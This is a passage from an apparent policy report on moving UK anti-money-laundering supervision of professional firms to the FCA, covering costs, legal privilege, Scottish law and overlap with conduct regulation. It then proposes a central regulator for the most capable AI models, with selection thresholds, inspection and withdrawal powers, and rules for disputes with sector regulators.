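Meanwhile, the PBSs must keep supervising for two to four years while preparing to give up the work. This gives capable inspectors good reason to look for other jobs and discourages the professional bodies from investing in new software. The Treasury considered letting OPBAS fine weak PBSs or publish their names during this period, but decided that OPBAS's existing powers were enough. Spotlight on Corruption's *Government sets out its plan for making the FCA the super regulator* warns that standards could slip just as FATF evaluates Britain again.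 That worry is reasonable given OPBAS's slow record with its existing powers.

### The cost of a second supervisor

The reform reduces the number of AML supervisors for the professions from 23 to one. But a law firm that now answers to one body for both AML and professional conduct will answer to two. In the Lords, the crossbencher Lord Vaux called the impact assessment for this part of the bill "almost laughably poor" because it relied on the AML rules staying the same and barely considered the cost of a second supervisor. Rose reports that Pitt-Watson was not aware of any calculation of that cost but did not expect it to be materially greater.

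The government's published figures do not settle the matter. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks official impact assessments, reviewed an estimate that the bill would bring net benefits of £1.6 billion, but the AML transfer was not among the 13 measures it listed as examined (RPC, 2026).

The bill funds the FCA's preparations, according to Mondaq's *Delivering the Leeds Reforms and more*. After that, supervised firms will fund the FCA's AML work through fees, which it has yet to set. Whether firms pay more overall depends on how much their professional bodies save. Suppose a body charges a firm £1,000 a year and spends £300 of it on AML. When the FCA takes over, the body no longer needs AML inspectors, but it still needs its office, computers and conduct investigators, so it saves only £200. If it passes that saving on and the FCA charges £300, the firm's total bill rises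 to £1,100, even though the FCA charges no more for AML supervision than the body spent on it.

ICAEW's *Handing AML supervision to FCA will increase costs for business* predicts higher costs and more fragmented information about firms. ICAEW is not neutral, because it is about to lose its supervisory role, but the government has not produced figures to refute its prediction. Keeping AML fees separate from the FCA's other income would be a simple safeguard, but Spotlight on Corruption notes that the government has not confirmed it will do this.

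### Expertise, privilege and Scotland

The FCA already supervises small firms, but it has little experience of sole practitioners in law and bookkeeping. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued that such firms need helplines, training and "hand-holding", according to Tax Adviser's *Amendments probe AML supervision changes* (2026). Ministers replied that the FCA would build specialist expertise. HM Treasury expects practitioners to continue drafting the guidance for lawyers and accountants, with the FCA approving it and the Treasury keeping a veto.

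That would preserve knowledge of the professions in the guidance but not necessarily among the inspectors. Kramer also understood that the FCA wanted professional bodies to continue much of the education unpaid, which she thought unrealistic. The ECB's record suggests that losing knowledge is a serious concern, since the ECB lost information about banks even with national supervisors on its teams. The FCA could recruit PBS staff or borrow them, as some respondents to the consultation proposed. The Treasury will not force it to subcontract work to the PBSs, because that would limit the FCA's independence.

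Lawyers were most concerned about legal professional privilege, which keeps legal advice between a lawyer and a client confidential. Of the 51 respondents who raised it, 43 came from the legal sector. Almost all wanted to keep the present rule, which prevents supervisors from using their information-gathering powers to demand privileged documents, and the Treasury agreed. It thinks routine AML checks rarely involve such documents, and the FCA will publish guidance on how to handle those that do. The FCA can go to court if a lawyer falsely claims privilege.

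Spotlight on Corruption makes the opposite objection, that the FCA will be too weak. If a solicitor handled the purchase of a £900,000 flat, the FCA could ask for the buyer's passport and bank statements, but not for a letter of legal advice in which the solicitor expressed doubts about who really owned the money. The Solicitors Regulation Authority says it needs such material to detect serious wrongdoing and does not use it against the client. The FCA could therefore see less of some files than the regulator it would replace. The Treasury has protected clients' confidentiality, but it has not explained how the FCA would make up for the lost information.

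The Scottish objections are partly technical. Respondents argued that under Scottish law a partnership dissolves and re-forms whenever a partner joins or leaves, so a firm might repeatedly lose its registration. The Treasury says supervisors should reduce the general risk of mistaken cancellations by giving notice and checking that a firm has stopped regulated work. It also promises to respect Scotland's separate legal system and to amend other laws where necessary.

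Scottish Legal News' *UK government plans will weaken fight against economic crime in Scotland* gives a more serious example. The FCA might ban a law firm from handling property sales while the firm still holds a family's money for a house. The Law Society of Scotland can now step in and complete the purchase, but it believes that neither it nor the FCA could do so after the reform. HM Treasury assumes that the firm's professional regulator may need to step in to protect clients in such cases. If the Law Society is right, the Treasury is relying on a power that the regulator will not have. The Law Society strongly opposes the transfer, but its claim is easy to check, and about two years remain to change the law.

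### Money laundering and misconduct

Consolidation has removed the boundaries between AML supervisors but created a new one between AML supervision and the regulation of professional conduct. If a solicitor accepts £400,000 from a new client without asking where it came from, the FCA could fine her firm for breaking the Money Laundering Regulations. The Solicitors Regulation Authority could also investigate the same failure as professional misconduct, and a tribunal could strike her off.

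Some respondents wanted the law to specify which regulator takes precedence, or to let only the FCA act when the same conduct breaks both sets of rules. The Treasury declined and will instead require the regulators to cooperate and give them a clear legal route for sharing files. It hopes they will coordinate inspections and penalties, and that professional regulators will be able to use the FCA's evidence.

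There are good reasons to let both regulators act, since a fine punishes the firm while striking off protects future clients, and the FCA cannot strike off a solicitor. But a duty to cooperate does not specify which regulator should start. The FCA might wait for the conduct investigation to establish what the solicitor knew, while the conduct regulator waited for the FCA's findings on her client checks. The Danish and Estonian supervisors were also exchanging information. A default rule, such as requiring the FCA to investigate first and report within six months, would let both regulators keep their powers and make one of them responsible for any delay.

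### A central body for the most capable AI models

Britain could combine both designs for AI. One regulator would take over responsibility for overseeing general-purpose models, but it would directly supervise only the most capable or widely used ones. Sector regulators would continue to oversee how businesses use AI. The EU's AI Office is the nearest existing equivalent.

The body would need powers over developers that British regulators lack. It would need to be able to inspect a model before release, including while the developer was using it internally, and to demand test results and incident records. It would also need the power to order a developer to correct, restrict or withdraw a model. OPBAS's experience suggests that the body should have a range of penalties too, because a regulator that can only issue a rebuke or impose a ban may do neither. All these powers would be weaker over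 developers based abroad.

The banking and AML systems suggest four ways of selecting models. Any one would be enough.

| Selection rule | Model for the rule | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it | The ECB's €30 billion threshold | Large new models, before release |
| It passes a set level in tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking | AMLA's risk scores | Capable models that were cheap to train |
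| Many organisations in at least three regulated sectors rely on it | AMLA's six-country test | Less advanced models whose faults would spread widely |
| The central body adds it, on its own initiative or at a regulator's request | The ECB's takeover power | Models that the other rules miss |

Parliament could set the types of test and let the central body update the thresholds, since a threshold for computing power may be out of date within a year or two. A developer should not be able to leave supervision by dropping just below a threshold. The ECB's three-year waiting period would be far too long for AI, but a year might work.

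The body would supervise the developer as well as the finished model, because some of the incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests. It could lead a joint team for each developer, with staff from the MHRA, the FCA and other regulators whose sectors relied on the model. This would reduce the loss of local knowledge that Haselmann and colleagues found at the ECB.

Information would have to move in three directions:

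- Developers would tell the central body about significant updates before releasing them, and about serious incidents and near misses within a day or so of discovering them.
- Sector regulators would pass on reports of faults, naming the model and version.
- The central body would send regulators its test results and warn them of known faults within days.

In the earlier example of the mixed-up files, the central body would receive all three reports. It could then order the developer to restore the previous version for everyone, which the ICO could not do as lead regulator.

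If Altavilla and colleagues are right about the ECB, staff may matter as much as powers. The AI Security Institute would be an obvious core for the new body, but some developers might be less frank with an institute that could fine them. A legal duty to provide information would recover some of what they held back, but it would not replace the informal warnings an engineer might give to a non-regulator.

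### Disputes between the central body and sector regulators

The most frequent disagreement would probably be about whether a fault lay in the model or in its use. Suppose a hospital's software tells a model to summarise letters in under 50 words, and the model leaves out a patient's allergy. The central body might blame the word limit, while the MHRA might think a good model would have kept the allergy and dropped something else. They could start by running the same letter through the model without the hospital's instructions. The central body would lead if the allergy was still missing, and the MHRA would lead if it reappeared. The MHRA should be able to stop the hospital from using the software while the two regulators investigate.

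Responsibility for modified models would be harder to allocate. A company might take a model whose weights are public, retrain it on 50,000 legal documents, and sell it to law firms. If the retrained model gave bad advice, the original developer could blame the retraining, and the company could blame the original model. The law would need to specify how much a company can change a model before taking on a developer's duties.

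Risk could also move to models outside the central body's list, as some risky lending moved to smaller banks. A business that wanted to avoid questions might choose a less capable model from a small developer. Sector regulators would therefore have to report which unlisted models their firms were adopting, so that the central body could take over supervision of a model before thousands of products used it.

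A company that sells its own chatbot would answer to the central body for the model and to sector regulators for some of what the chatbot did. If the chatbot gave unlawful investment advice because the company had trained it carelessly, both the FCA and the central body might want to fine the company. The law could let both investigate but require them to agree on one penalty for the same failure. If they did not agree by a set deadline, one of them would decide.

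The Scottish house purchase points to a less obvious problem. If the central body ordered a dangerous model offline, hundreds of hospitals might lose the tool that sorted their urgent letters. The MHRA could tell hospitals not to use a device, but it could not make the developer keep an older version running while they found a replacement. If the central body could withdraw a model, it would therefore also need the power to require a safe substitute or an orderly shutdown. It would also need a duty to consult the affected regulators before withdrawing a model, unless the danger was immediate.
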